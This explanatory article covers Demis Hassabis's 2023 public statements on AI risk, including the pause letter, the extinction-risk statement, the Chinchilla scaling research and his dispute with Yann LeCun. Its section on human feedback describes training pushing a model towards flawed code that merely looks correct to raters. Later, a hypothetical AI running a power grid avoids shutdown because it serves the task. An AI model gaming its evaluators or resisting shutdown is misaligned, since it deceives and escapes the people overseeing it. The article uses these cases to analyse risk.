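# Demis Hassabis's 2023 public statements on AI risk and caution

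## Hassabis, DeepMind and the AI risk debate at the start of 2023

Demis Hassabis is a British AI researcher who co-founded the London company DeepMind (called Google DeepMind from 2023) in 2010 and led it until August 2026. During 2023, as the chatbot ChatGPT was bringing AI to a mass public, he urged his industry to be careful, signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, compared AI risk with climate change, and called for international bodies to deal with it. Some critics thought he exaggerated. Others thought that anyone who believed such things should slow down, and his own company kept building more capable systems all year. How much weight his warnings deserve depends partly on that conduct. It also depends on the technical question of whether the methods that controlled the behavior of chatbots in 2023 would keep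 working on far more capable systems.

### From chess to Google DeepMind

Hassabis comes from a poor immigrant family in North London and was a chess prodigy by five, according to the publisher's account of Mallaby's biography *The Infinity Machine* (2026). TIME's January 2023 profile, *DeepMind’s CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He’s Urging Caution*, adds that at 12 he was the second-best player in the world for his age. At 15 he came second in a magazine competition with a game about shooting falling chess pieces, which earned him a week's work experience at the video-game studio Bullfrog. He helped design its hit *Theme Park*, took a degree at Cambridge, founded a game company and then did a doctorate in neuroscience. He told TIME that this path looks random only to someone who does not know he had AI in mind the whole time.

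Hassabis explained the thinking behind DeepMind to Patel in *Inside Google’s big AI shuffle*, a podcast interview for The Verge. In 2010 deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, was new, and suitable chips were becoming available. Hassabis and his co-founders thought that a focused effort on general learning systems, with some ideas from neuroscience, would make fast progress. They specialised in reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things, receives a numerical reward when it does well, and adjusts itself to earn more. An early DeepMind system learned the arcade game *Breakout* this way, playing it millions of times with points as its reward. Hassabis said games suited the method because winning or scoring is a very clear objective for the program.

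Google executives saw the *Breakout* program in 2013, and Google bought DeepMind the next year. TIME puts the price at about $500 million, while ITPro's *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis steps aside amid Google leadership shake-up* estimates it at $650 million. Hassabis turned down a larger offer from Facebook, in part, he said, because Google accepted DeepMind's ethical limits as part of the deal. He also wanted access to Google's computers.

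For nine years DeepMind stayed largely separate from Google's products. It worked towards general AI and applied AI to science, and its reputation rested on two results. In March 2016 its program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. By the summer of 2022 AlphaFold had predicted the 3D structure of nearly every known protein, work for which Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. At the start of 2023 Hassabis had the standing of a scientist, and DeepMind had no chatbot on the market.

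OpenAI, a rival laboratory that started in 2015, put less faith in games than DeepMind did. Much of its research went into training neural networks on vast quantities of data from the internet. When it released ChatGPT in late 2022, Hassabis was surprised by the public's appetite for language models, but not by the technology. He told Patel that DeepMind, OpenAI and the start-up Anthropic all had models of roughly the same ability.

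Google had a second AI group, Google Brain, which Jeff Dean ran and which worked more closely with the product teams. On 20 April 2023 Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent Alphabet, announced that Google Brain would merge with DeepMind. In his note to staff, which Google published, he put Hassabis in charge of the new Google DeepMind and made Dean chief scientist. Alba and Love (2023), reporting for Bloomberg, called the merger Google's latest move to keep from falling behind in the AI race, while Hassabis described ChatGPT's part in the decision as indirect. The merger made Hassabis responsible for Google's most capable general models, beginning with the Gemini family that the merged teams were building that year. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported that he left the post in the summer of 2026 to become the unit's chairman and Alphabet's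 chief scientist.

### The worries of the time, and what AGI meant

At the start of 2023, people associated a range of risks with AI, some of them already visible. The January profile in TIME mentions a drug-design system that its builders had found could easily propose deadly chemicals, and ChatGPT, which faced criticism for racism and misinformation. Policy experts inside the laboratories were asking what to do about a model that a hostile state could commandeer for hacking campaigns. All of these risks involve people misusing a system or a system working badly.

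A different worry was that developers might be unable to control future systems as capable as themselves, or more so. Only a minority had taken an interest in this risk, but it quickly gained public attention. In March 2023 more than a thousand technologists and researchers signed an open letter, the pause letter, asking for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model. Bove (2023), in *CEO of Google’s DeepMind says we could be ‘just a few years’*, cites an April Stanford University survey in which 36% of the AI experts polled said that the technology could lead to a "nuclear-level catastrophe". Because "could" covers a wide range of probabilities, the figure is better evidence that the fear had become respectable than of how large the experts thought the danger was.

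Much of this second worry concerns artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Hassabis used the term for a system that "basically has all the cognitive capabilities that humans have", as he put it to Patel, and that can work across a wide range of mental tasks without special preparation. His standard is more demanding than the commercial one others in the industry use, which is whether a system can do economically valuable work better or more cheaply than people. Two years later he told Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military*, that his definition had never changed, and he added a test of whether the system could have arrived at general relativity from the information Einstein had.

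Hassabis thought AGI might come soon. On stage in May 2023 he said it could be "just a few years, maybe within a decade away", and in July he said he would not be surprised to see something like it within the next decade. He expressed considerable uncertainty both times. These estimates matter for interpreting his other statements that year, because his gravest warnings were about those future systems. He did not think the chatbots then on the market could threaten humanity.

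### Alignment, human feedback and the scaling question

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. This is comparatively easy for a program that plays *Breakout*, because the designers want points and a computer can count them. A computer can't count helpfulness or honesty in the same way. A language model that has only been trained to predict the next word of internet text will continue a racist rant as fluently as a recipe.

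The main remedy for chatbots in 2023 was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that human raters prefer. In the first step, the model writes two replies to the same request, a rater marks the better one, and the developers collect many thousands of these choices.

With these choices the developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict what raters will like. It takes in a request and an answer and puts out a single number, *r*. In the usual formulation, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their two numbers:

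P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the two answers score the same, the formula gives 50%. If A scores two points more than B, it gives about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

In the third step, developers train the chatbot by reinforcement learning, with the reward model's score replacing the points in *Breakout*. The chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, because the reward model's scores are unreliable for answers unlike any the raters saw.

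RLHF trains a model to maximise predicted human approval. This works well when people approve of answers because they are true and useful, and RLHF did improve the models of the time. DeepMind had a chatbot, Sparrow, which it never released as a separate product. In a second interview with TIME, for the magazine's 2023 list of influential people in AI, Hassabis said that reinforcement learning had helped to cut how often Sparrow broke its rules of behaviour from 10% to 1%. He did not say how DeepMind had measured this and, more importantly, such a count can include only the errors that somebody recognises.

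This is where the scaling question comes in: will alignment methods that work on present models still work on much more capable ones?

Suppose a rater has to choose between two three-sentence summaries of a news article. She reads the article, sees that one summary has the wrong person resigning, and picks the other. This takes a few minutes, and her choice is useful evidence of which summary is better. Now suppose each answer is a 10,000-line computer program. She can't read them both, so she runs each one a few times, finds that both appear to work, and picks the one with the neater layout, which contains a security flaw. Trained on her choice, the reward model gives higher scores to neat layout but doesn't penalize the flaw. Reinforcement learning then pushes the chatbot towards programs that look right on a quick check.

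No one in this example has made a careless mistake, and hiring more raters of the same skill would not help much. The training signal weakens when the model's work becomes too hard for its judge to check, which happens on more tasks as models become more capable. For a system with the full range of human abilities, working faster than any person, it might happen on most tasks. Researchers call methods meant to let people supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check "scalable oversight". Sparrow's fall from 10% to 1% is not evidence of whether such methods will succeed, because people could still spot that model's breaches.

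"Scaling" also, and more commonly, refers in AI to whether models keep getting more capable as developers add computing power and data, and Hassabis often used it in this sense. DeepMind's influential Chinchilla research of early 2022 found that many leading models had been trained inefficiently and showed how to get more capability from the same amount of computing. When Patel asked how far off AGI was, Hassabis said that existing techniques might keep improving with scale, or might "hit a brick wall" and require new inventions. He thought nobody yet knew which, and his policy was to push hard on both scaling and new inventions.

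Whether models will keep growing more capable is a separate question from whether they can be aligned. As models improve, the methods for controlling them could keep pace or fall behind. If anything, progress in capability makes alignment more pressing, because it brings closer the systems whose work raters cannot judge. A remark by Hassabis that systems will "scale" is therefore no evidence of whether he thought RLHF would.

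### The statements of 2023 in order

TIME published the best-known of Hassabis's 2023 statements, that he would advocate "not moving fast and breaking things", in a profile on 12 January 2023. Perrigo, who conducted the interview, wrote in April 2025 that it took place in November 2022, a few weeks before the release of ChatGPT, and the magazine's second interview gives the same month. The profile discusses ChatGPT at some length because the magazine finished the article later. Hassabis was therefore not reacting to the chatbot boom, although most readers read the line during it.

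His main public statements, with the commitments that Google made as a company in July, run as follows:

- **12 January:** TIME, magazine interview (November 2022).
- **20 April:** memo to staff on the merger, which Google DeepMind (2023) published the same day.
- **2 May:** the Wall Street Journal's Future of Everything Festival, interview on stage.
- **24 May:** joint statement with the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, in the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023).
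- **30 May:** the extinction-risk statement, signature, which the organisers announced in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).
- **10 July:** The Verge's podcast *Decoder*, interview with Patel.
- **21 July:** the White House, company commitment.
- **26 July:** the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, company commitment.
- **Second half of the year:** TIME, magazine interview.
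- **24 October:** The Guardian, newspaper interview.
- **24 October:** public talk in Toronto, in the Public Policy Forum's *Demis Hassabis on AI at ‘a pivotal moment in human history’* (2023).

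## Why he urged caution but opposed a pause

### The warning in TIME

Hassabis rejected "move fast and break things", an old Facebook motto that encouraged engineers to release technology first and fix its problems later. To explain why, TIME wrote that this culture had helped Facebook reach 3 billion users but left the company unprepared when disinformation, hate speech and incitement to genocide appeared on its platform. Hassabis saw AI heading the same way. He thought the field was "on the cusp" of making tools that could deeply damage human civilisation, and he asked his competitors to be more careful. He said some developers were like "experimentalists, many of whom don't realize they're holding dangerous material".

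On this account, the problem is ignorance. A chemist who doesn't know that a flask holds an explosive may shake it, and the remedy is to find out what is in the flask. Hassabis's requests that year, such as careful experiments and better tests, fit this diagnosis well. But the diagnosis doesn't cover a developer who understands the danger and continues because a rival would otherwise build the technology first.

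TIME also described his remarks as calls for the AI race to slow down, but in the words it quoted, he asked only for care. In May he told the Wall Street Journal's festival that he saw no reason for progress to slow and that it might even accelerate, as Bove reported.

In the same interview, Hassabis also suggested that AI researchers might soon have to stop publishing their findings openly. He complained of "freeloaders" who read the published research without contributing to it, including nation states he would not name. If DeepMind kept a discovery secret from a hostile state, it would also be keeping it from OpenAI. Hassabis acknowledged this overlap in July, when he told Patel that both commercial and safety considerations affect what a company should release openly.

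### The Chinchilla decision

DeepMind had already faced such a choice in early 2022, with the Chinchilla research. The question behind it was how a developer with a fixed amount of computing power should spend it. A language model's parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it, and tokens are the words and parts of words that it learns from. The computing that a training run needs, *C*, is roughly six times the number of parameters, *N*, multiplied by the number of tokens, *D*:

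C ≈ 6 × N × D

A developer who doubles the size of the model must therefore halve the amount of text or find more computing power. Earlier research by Kaplan and colleagues had favoured size, calculating that a developer with ten times more computing power should make the model 5.5 times larger and increase the text only 1.8 times. The industry largely followed this advice and trained most of the biggest models of the time on about 300 billion tokens, whatever their size.

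To check it, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on varying amounts of text. For each amount of computing power, they looked for the model size that predicted text most accurately. All three of their analyses found that model size and the amount of training text should grow in about equal proportion. With ten times more computing power, a model should be about 3.2 times larger and learn from about 3.2 times more text. They thought Kaplan and colleagues had gone wrong partly by using the same training schedule for every model, which distorted the comparison between short and long runs.

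DeepMind tested the prediction against its own model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Using the same amount of computing, the team trained Chinchilla, which was a quarter of the size, on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla averaged 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. A group of 73 forecasters had expected the best score to reach 63.4% by June 2023, and Chinchilla beat that more than a year early. Because it was smaller, it also needed less computing for each answer. Chinchilla was more capable but not safer in every way. When the researchers let both models generate text freely, an automatic classifier rated the results about equally toxic.

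Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledged that they had only two large training runs to compare, but their finding has lasted. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, still gives the resulting rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter. It adds that this ratio is best only for a fixed training budget. A company that expects millions of users may do better to train a smaller model for longer, since each answer will then cost less to produce.

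Anyone could use this result to build a more capable model without buying more chips. Hassabis told TIME that DeepMind's internal ethics board had discussed whether publishing it would be unethical, because less scrupulous firms might use the research to release more powerful systems without firm safeguards. DeepMind published it anyway, partly because, he said, "we weren't the only people to know" about the inefficiency.

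This reason has some force. If other laboratories already knew, DeepMind's silence would not have kept the idea secret for long, and it would have denied other researchers a way to do the same work with less energy. But the board was worried about firms without many scruples, and those firms may not have known. Even if a few well-funded competitors had worked it out for themselves, everyone else may still have been training models the old way and learned of the idea only when it was published.

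The method appears to have been easy to copy. About a year later, the chip company Cerebras released a family of models trained on the Chinchilla recipe. For *Cerebras-GPT* (2023), its researchers estimated part of DeepMind's results by reading points off a graph in the Chinchilla paper, and their own experiments on a different collection of text confirmed that 20 tokens per parameter was close to the best ratio. Nothing suggests that Cerebras was one of the firms the board feared, but a less careful company could have read the same graph. It is impossible to know how many months DeepMind's silence would have delayed such a company.

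Competition also limited Hassabis's caution in this decision. His board had identified a danger and debated it, but DeepMind went ahead, partly because of what others already knew. He later gave a similar reason for refusing to sign the pause letter.

### What caution meant in practice

Hassabis wanted developers to look ahead, to test systems before releasing them, and to limit who could use the most powerful ones.

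Hassabis compared AI with social media to explain to Patel why foresight was needed. He said social media had been an "incredible growth story" and had done a lot of good, but people realised some 15 years later that it also had unintended consequences. He wanted AI developers to ask in advance what problems they would cause if they succeeded. He accepted that they would still make mistakes, because nobody can predict everything about a new technology.

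The comparison with social media holds for timing. By the time the harms of social media were obvious, billions of people were using it, and a company can't easily withdraw a product it has built its business around. Waiting for harms to become obvious would be riskier still with the AGI that Hassabis expected. Facebook could at least try to repair its platform after the damage, but people who had lost control of a system more capable than themselves might not get a second chance.

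It explains the causes less well. Facebook's engineers failed to imagine the consequences, but the company also had a great deal to gain from growing quickly, and foresight doesn't remove that incentive. Google was in a similar position in 2023. When Patel asked Hassabis how he reconciled the need to win in the market with his requests for regulation, Hassabis called it a "creative tension" and said that Google wanted to be "bold and responsible". In the same interview he described himself as incredibly competitive and said that his researchers wanted to be first.

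He repeated his advice about testing more than any other. In March he said developers should use the scientific method to understand their systems before releasing them, according to Axios' *AI leader says field's new territory is promising but risky* (2023). At the Wall Street Journal's festival in May he asked for "very careful controlled experiments to understand what the underlying system does". In October he told his audience in Toronto that AI was too important for the Silicon Valley habit of breaking things and fixing them afterwards, the Public Policy Forum reported.

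In an interview during the Davos meeting in early 2023, Hassabis told Fulterer (2023), in *Deepmind founder Demis Hassabis*, that nobody can test a learning system completely, so eliminating its errors would be very difficult. He said a chatbot that invents things is harmless enough as entertainment, but asked how many mistakes people should tolerate in medical advice. In July he told Patel that researchers had plenty of good suggestions for safety tests, but that these were still "theoretical and philosophical" and needed to become practical. At the time, developers had nothing better than human raters.

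The tests his caution depended on did not yet exist in the form he wanted. He concluded that researchers should build them quickly. One could equally conclude that developers should hold back their most capable models until the tests were ready, which is close to what supporters of a pause believed.

His best example of caution about access was AlphaFold. Before DeepMind released AlphaFold's protein structures, he told Patel, it consulted more than 30 experts, including specialists in biosecurity and bioethics. They overwhelmingly thought the benefits outweighed the risks, and after hearing their advice DeepMind made small changes to the set of structures it released. With general-purpose models, he worried about people who lacked the skill to build one but could adapt one that had been made public. He thought open release was acceptable in 2023 because the models were not yet powerful enough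 to be very risky. Later, governments would have to consider how to restrict, control or monitor access. He said he had no answers about how they should do it, since this was a question for the whole of society.

DeepMind's own staff reviewed its releases through the Institutional Review Committee, an internal ethics board with members from all areas of the company. Its chair, chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim, told TIME that the committee passed disagreements up to DeepMind's executives, who made the final decision. When the magazine asked what would happen if DeepMind's leaders disagreed with Alphabet's, or if someone crossed DeepMind's published "red lines" against uses such as surveillance and weapons, she replied only, "We haven't had that issue yet." Hassabis would not confirm the existence of an independent ethics board once rumoured to be part of the Google acquisition. TIME also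 cites a Wall Street Journal report that in 2021 Alphabet ended years of talks about giving DeepMind an independent legal structure.

Nor did Hassabis say what test result would stop a release. Without such a threshold, a company can learn a lot from testing its models and still release any of them. DeepMind did delay its chatbot Sparrow to work on features such as citing sources, but Hassabis set out no general standard that a model had to meet. A harder test of his caution came six weeks after the Toronto talk, when *Introducing Gemini* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2023) presented Google's most capable model.

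### The pause letter and his refusal

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the pause letter on 22 March 2023. The institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with AI experts including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. According to Kahn (2023), the early signatories included Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, head of Stability AI.

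Much of the reasoning in the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) resembles Hassabis's own. The letter said that laboratories were racing to build systems that not even their creators could understand, predict or reliably control, and that developers should build powerful systems only once they were confident that the risks would be manageable. During the proposed pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules, and outside experts would audit whether developers followed them. Other AI research could continue.

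Hassabis did not sign the letter, and neither did Sam Altman of OpenAI or Dario Amodei of Anthropic. He explained his reasons to Mallaby, whose biography draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with him, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*. His explanation is a recollection, published three years after the letter, and he may have sharpened his arguments since.

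Hassabis told Mallaby that a six-month moratorium "doesn't help". It would be useless if only the signatories stopped, because the whole world, including China, would have to take part. He also asked who would have monitored it. He thought a pause could have made matters worse. He imagined a ten-year moratorium in which AI research slowed but companies kept developing better chips and data centres. When it ended, a programming prodigy in his parents' garage would have a home computer as powerful as a data centre. Hassabis thought the race was already "insane", but at least the few leading developers all knew each other. After a moratorium, everyone would be at the mercy of "random actors".

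Evidence from 2023 suggests he held at least the first of these views at the time. In July Patel asked him what would happen if the large powers agreed on rules and North Korea or Iran ignored them. Hassabis thought this possible, and said he had been urging the British, American and European governments to aim for international safeguards. Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (February 2025) reported that he still held much the same view, that rules work only if most nations agree to them. The evidence that he held the view about chips is what he told Mallaby.

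### The overhang in numbers

That argument is usually called hardware overhang. Computing power builds up while AI training is halted, which allows a sudden jump when training resumes. Developers might then go straight from a familiar model to a far more capable one, without intermediate models to learn from. Cheaper computing might also let many more people train dangerous systems.

How serious this is depends almost entirely on how long the halt lasts. If the computing power a dollar buys doubled every two years, for example, it would grow by a factor of 2^(t/2) after *t* years. The cost of a training run that initially required $100 million would fall as shown below.

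| Length of halt | Computing power per dollar | Cost of the same training run |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.2 times | $84 million |
| 2 years | 2 times | $50 million |
| 5 years | 5.7 times | $18 million |
| 10 years | 32 times | $3 million |

Hassabis answered a request for a six-month pause with an example that covered ten years. Over ten years, a training run that only a handful of companies could afford comes within reach of thousands. Six months makes very little difference, because a company could get the same increase in computing power at any time by spending about a fifth more.

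On these assumptions, the garage is an exaggeration even over ten years. If the original run needed a data centre with 10,000 chips, about 310 of the new chips would do the same work, which is more realistic for a small company than for a teenager. Getting down to a single chip would take nearly 27 years.

Better methods would also get more from the same chips, as Chinchilla showed, and scientists could have kept looking for them because the letter exempted most AI research. If these methods also doubled the value of each chip every two years, the combined gain over ten years would be about 1,000 times, and ten chips could replace the 10,000, which makes the prodigy much easier to believe in. Over six months, the combined gain would still be only 1.4 times.

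### Which objections survive

Hassabis's objection about participation doesn't fit the proposal very well. The letter called for a pause that would be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors", and it asked governments to impose a moratorium if companies could not arrange this quickly. If only the signatories had halted, the plan would have failed. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) added that only a very small number of developers could train such models, and that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. It gave no estimate of how far behind those countries were, but a short halt by the leaders plainly needs fewer participants than a long one.

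Hassabis's description of the industry supports the organisers' case. If there were only a few leading developers and they all knew each other, an agreement among them was more feasible in 2023 than it would be later. He ran one of them, so when he asked who would have stopped, the answer depended partly on him. He could have offered to stop if OpenAI and Anthropic did too. The organisers suspected that the laboratories would welcome a pause but felt unable to stop alone, and thought that a public commitment by all of them would relieve the pressure. Chinchilla had presented a similar problem. If a company always acts on the prediction that its rivals will go ahead anyway, it makes them more likely to do so.

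His question about monitoring is harder to answer. The organisers proposed measuring a model's power by the total computation used to train it, so a pause could apply to training runs above some threshold. This is a sensible start, because very large runs need very large data centres, which are hard to hide. But somebody has to inspect those data centres, and the letter listed new regulators and the tracking of large pools of computing power among the things governments still had to create. In the spring of 2023, the companies would therefore largely have had to trust each other to comply, and the government moratorium that was supposed to solve this problem would have faced it too.

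The overhang argument fails against a six-month pause but is stronger against the longer one that might have followed. The letter called for "at least" six months and for safety rules that would make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". As Hassabis kept saying, nobody had tests that could show this. If the laboratories had still lacked them in September, they would have had to resume training with the main problem unsolved or prolong the pause, and chips and better methods begin to matter in a prolonged pause. Even then, most of the danger comes from ending a pause without rules, because a regulator that was tracking large data centres could let developers resume in small steps.

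The organisers conceded that the measures they wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". This concession supports Hassabis's simplest complaint, that six months would not help, better than his arguments about China or garages do. A pause short enough to avoid an overhang was probably too short to build the institutions that would justify it. The organisers replied that a pause could help gather the political will for slower reforms, citing biology as a precedent. Scientists had halted experiments with recombinant DNA, and at the 1975 Asilomar conference they and government experts prohibited some experiments and wrote rules for doing others safely. The field then made huge progress. The precedent is encouraging, but the AI laboratories of 2023 were competing for a mass market and had much more money at stake in restarting.

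Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI risk, also refused to sign the letter, which Mallaby takes as indirect support for Hassabis's view. Both men thought the letter would achieve little, but Yudkowsky refused because he wanted governments to ban frontier development outright and enforce the ban, by bombing data centres if necessary. Someone who thinks a six-month pause is useless might want a longer one or none at all, depending on how dangerous he thinks it is to continue.

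Hassabis's question about monitoring also applies to his own preference, which was to continue carefully. In TIME, he urged his competitors to be more cautious but did not say who would check whether they were, whereas the pause letter asked for outside auditors.

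## The extinction-risk statement: why he signed and why others objected

Ten weeks after the pause letter appeared, Hassabis signed a much shorter statement that asked for neither a pause nor auditors. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, published it on 30 May 2023. In one 22-word sentence, the signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 researchers, engineers and executives signed it, according to Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*.

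Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on AI, headed the list of signatories to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. Altman and Amodei signed, although both had refused to sign the pause letter. So did much of Google's AI leadership, including DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg, its chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim, the AlphaGo scientist David Silver, and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google. The organisers noted in their press release that no leader from Meta had signed.

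Dan Hendrycks, who directs the center, deliberately left remedies out of the statement. Some critics of the pause letter had agreed with it about the danger but disliked the halt it proposed. Hendrycks told The New York Times that a list of 30 interventions would have diluted the message, as quoted in The Verge's report on the statement, *Top AI researchers and CEOs warn against 'risk of extinction'*.

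### What a signature asserted

The one-sentence statement ranks extinction risk from AI as a priority but contains no probability, date, remedy or account of how extinction would happen. Its wording covers both terrorists who use AI to design a pathogen and a system that escapes human control.

Yudkowsky had thought the pause letter far too weak, but he could sign the extinction-risk statement alongside people who run AI companies. He called it "a tent large enough to include me" and told Fast Company that it sounds true both to someone who thinks the problem is more or less under control and to someone who expects AGI to kill everyone by default.

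Signatories' estimates elsewhere are just as varied. *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out* (Royle, 2026) reports that Hinton puts the chance of human extinction within three decades at 10% to 20%, while Amodei sees a 25% chance of the future going "really, really badly", a broader outcome than extinction. Ibrahim would say only that the chance is "not zero" and that anything more precise would be a guess. Hassabis's estimate can't be inferred from his signature.

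The organisers' press release made the claim sound stronger. In its headline, scientists warned of a "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", which readers could easily take to mean that the two dangers are equally large. The signatories had agreed only that both deserve priority.

Even so, a signature commits the signer to something. One rough way to rank dangers is by expected deaths, the number of people who would die multiplied by the probability, *p*, that it happens. For the extinction of about 8 billion people:

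expected deaths = *p* × 8 billion

If *p* is one in a thousand, the result is 8 million expected deaths, more than the official worldwide death toll of COVID-19, but it falls to eight if *p* is one in a billion. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely can therefore sign without contradiction, but someone who thinks only that the risk is above zero has no good reason to call it a global priority. The word "mitigating" also implies that people can reduce the risk.

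The sentence offers no evidence for any of this. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said that much of the wider debate was "more rhetoric than grounded analysis" (quoted in the institute's *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence*, 2023). That is a fair description of the statement, but the organisers wanted to create common knowledge, in which people share a belief and also know that they share it. A researcher who worries privately may keep quiet because she expects her colleagues to laugh, and she has less to fear once she sees Hinton and Hassabis on a public list. Hendrycks said that many people in the field had such private concerns.

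A list of signatories can make a subject respectable, but the organisers collected only the names of people who agreed, so the list doesn't show how many experts disagree.

### His reasons at three dates

Hassabis first explained his signature at length in July, about six weeks later, when Patel asked how he could sign such a warning and still compete for the market. He said of the danger, "I don't think it's likely", and that he did not know the timescale. He still thought people should consider what AI systems might be able to do as they approached AGI. He said that nobody was near that point and that he was not talking about the technology of the next few years. But he wanted researchers, governments and civil society to use the time they had, perhaps five or ten years, so that they would not first face these questions "on the eve of them happening". For now, this mostly meant research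 into better tests.

In an interview The Guardian published on 24 October, Hassabis put more emphasis on wanting the risk to be a credible topic of discussion. He also said he would have added a line to the statement about AI's benefits.

Hassabis gave his fullest explanation retrospectively, in Mallaby's 2026 biography. He said he had "thought long and hard" before signing and repeated that he would have liked an extra sentence on the benefits. He signed because he thought credible people needed to oppose the idea that there was no risk. He said nobody knew the percentage or the timescale, but the risk was "nonzero" and he suspected it was significant. He also expected things to go well if developers had enough time to do the work properly, and called himself a cautious optimist.

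Much of Hassabis's account stayed the same over time. In July 2023 and in the biography, he refused to give a probability or a date, and he always treated the risk as coming from future systems. His wish for a line about benefits was already on record in October 2023, so at least that part of his later account was not an afterthought. The concern with credibility also dates from October 2023 or earlier.

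His emphasis on the size of the risk did change, from "I don't think it's likely" to "significant". Both can be true, since most people would call a 10% chance of a plane crash unlikely but still intolerable. His published remarks don't show whether he held one view throughout and stressed the reassuring half of it on a podcast about Google's products, or became more worried as the models improved.

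Hassabis also told Mallaby, his biographer, that the statement would have been unnecessary if people like Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, had not been saying there was nothing to see. Countering them could have been a motive in May, because LeCun had been mocking fears of superintelligence since at least April. But Hassabis didn't mention LeCun in July, and their best-known quarrel came in October. That quarrel may have made LeCun more prominent in Hassabis's memory of his decision to sign.

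Hassabis thought the statement had worked because, if someone now said that LeCun saw no need for a debate about safety, others could reply that Hinton, Bengio, Amodei and Hassabis did see a need. This is a good answer to the claim that all serious scientists dismiss the risk, but it doesn't help decide which scientists are right.

### LeCun's case that the fear was unfounded

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio. Two weeks after the statement, he told a press event in Paris that the idea of AI as a grave threat to humanity was "preposterously ridiculous" (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). He said there was "no question" that machines would eventually outsmart people, though not for many years. In October he told the Financial Times that such machines would do our bidding and remain "under our control".

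LeCun argued that being intelligent doesn't mean wanting to dominate. The smartest humans don't rule the others, he said, and Einstein was neither rich nor powerful. He blamed science fiction for the expectation that a machine smarter than humans would take over. He also argued that people decide what to build, and in a post quoted by Futurism he wrote that AI is not "some natural phenomenon beyond our control". He thought developers could encode a "moral character" in their systems, much as societies govern people's behavior with laws. If that failed, he argued, people could still switch off the data centre running the system.

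The worry about control doesn't depend on a system having ambition, though he was right that intelligence and ambition differ. Suppose a company instructs a very capable system to keep a power grid running as cheaply as possible. The system can't do this if someone turns it off, so avoiding shutdown would help with the task even though nobody made it ambitious. Encoding a moral character would solve the problem if developers knew how to do it reliably in a system more capable than themselves. Whether they can is again the scaling question.

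LeCun also thought the debate was premature. He told the Financial Times that the models of 2023 could not plan or really reason, and that no car could teach itself to drive in about 20 hours, as a 17-year-old can. He wanted to see a design that could rival a cat at learning before anyone debated extinction. He compared regulating the most advanced AI at that point to regulating jet airliners in 1925, before they existed. In Paris he had made the same comparison with turbojets, which engineers eventually made extremely reliable.

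Hassabis largely agreed with LeCun about the models of the day. In July he told Patel that chatbots still lacked planning, reasoning and memory. But he and LeCun disagreed about what to do in the meantime. LeCun argued that nobody can make a machine safe before there is a design to examine. Hassabis expected AGI perhaps within a decade and thought the safety research might take about as long, so waiting for a design could mean starting too late.

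The comparison with jets has a weakness that LeCun did not address in these interviews. Jets became reliable partly because investigators studied crashes and engineers changed later designs. People can learn this way when a failure kills everyone on one aircraft but leaves the rest of the world intact.

He could expect the same of AI because he thought progress would be gradual. On 2 April, according to a collection of his posts in DailyAI, he wrote that people were "hyperventilating" about AI risk only because they believed in a "hard take-off", the idea that humanity is doomed the minute someone turns on a superintelligent system. If capabilities grow in small steps, weaker systems should fail first, in ways that people can notice and correct. The comparison with jets holds fairly well in that case, but not if there is a large jump or the early failures are hard to notice. Much of the factual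 dispute is over which case is more likely, and neither man had strong evidence about that in 2023.

LeCun's simplest argument was that "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it." In his reply, which he gave to Mallaby, Hassabis agreed that a safe way to build AI might exist, though nobody had yet found it, and that control might even prove easier than expected. But he asked what would "stop half the world building it the wrong way" if LeCun built it correctly. Hassabis gave this answer in retrospect, but he had raised a narrower form of the problem in July 2023, when he asked what could be done about bad actors who get hold of a powerful system and adapt it.

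This is a good argument against LeCun in particular, because he wanted developers to make powerful models openly available. The more people can build or modify such a system, the more of them must show the restraint he was relying on. LeCun did accept rules for products, such as driving-assistance software in cars, but those rules mainly bind companies that sell things, rather than someone who modifies a downloaded model to attack a hospital's computers.

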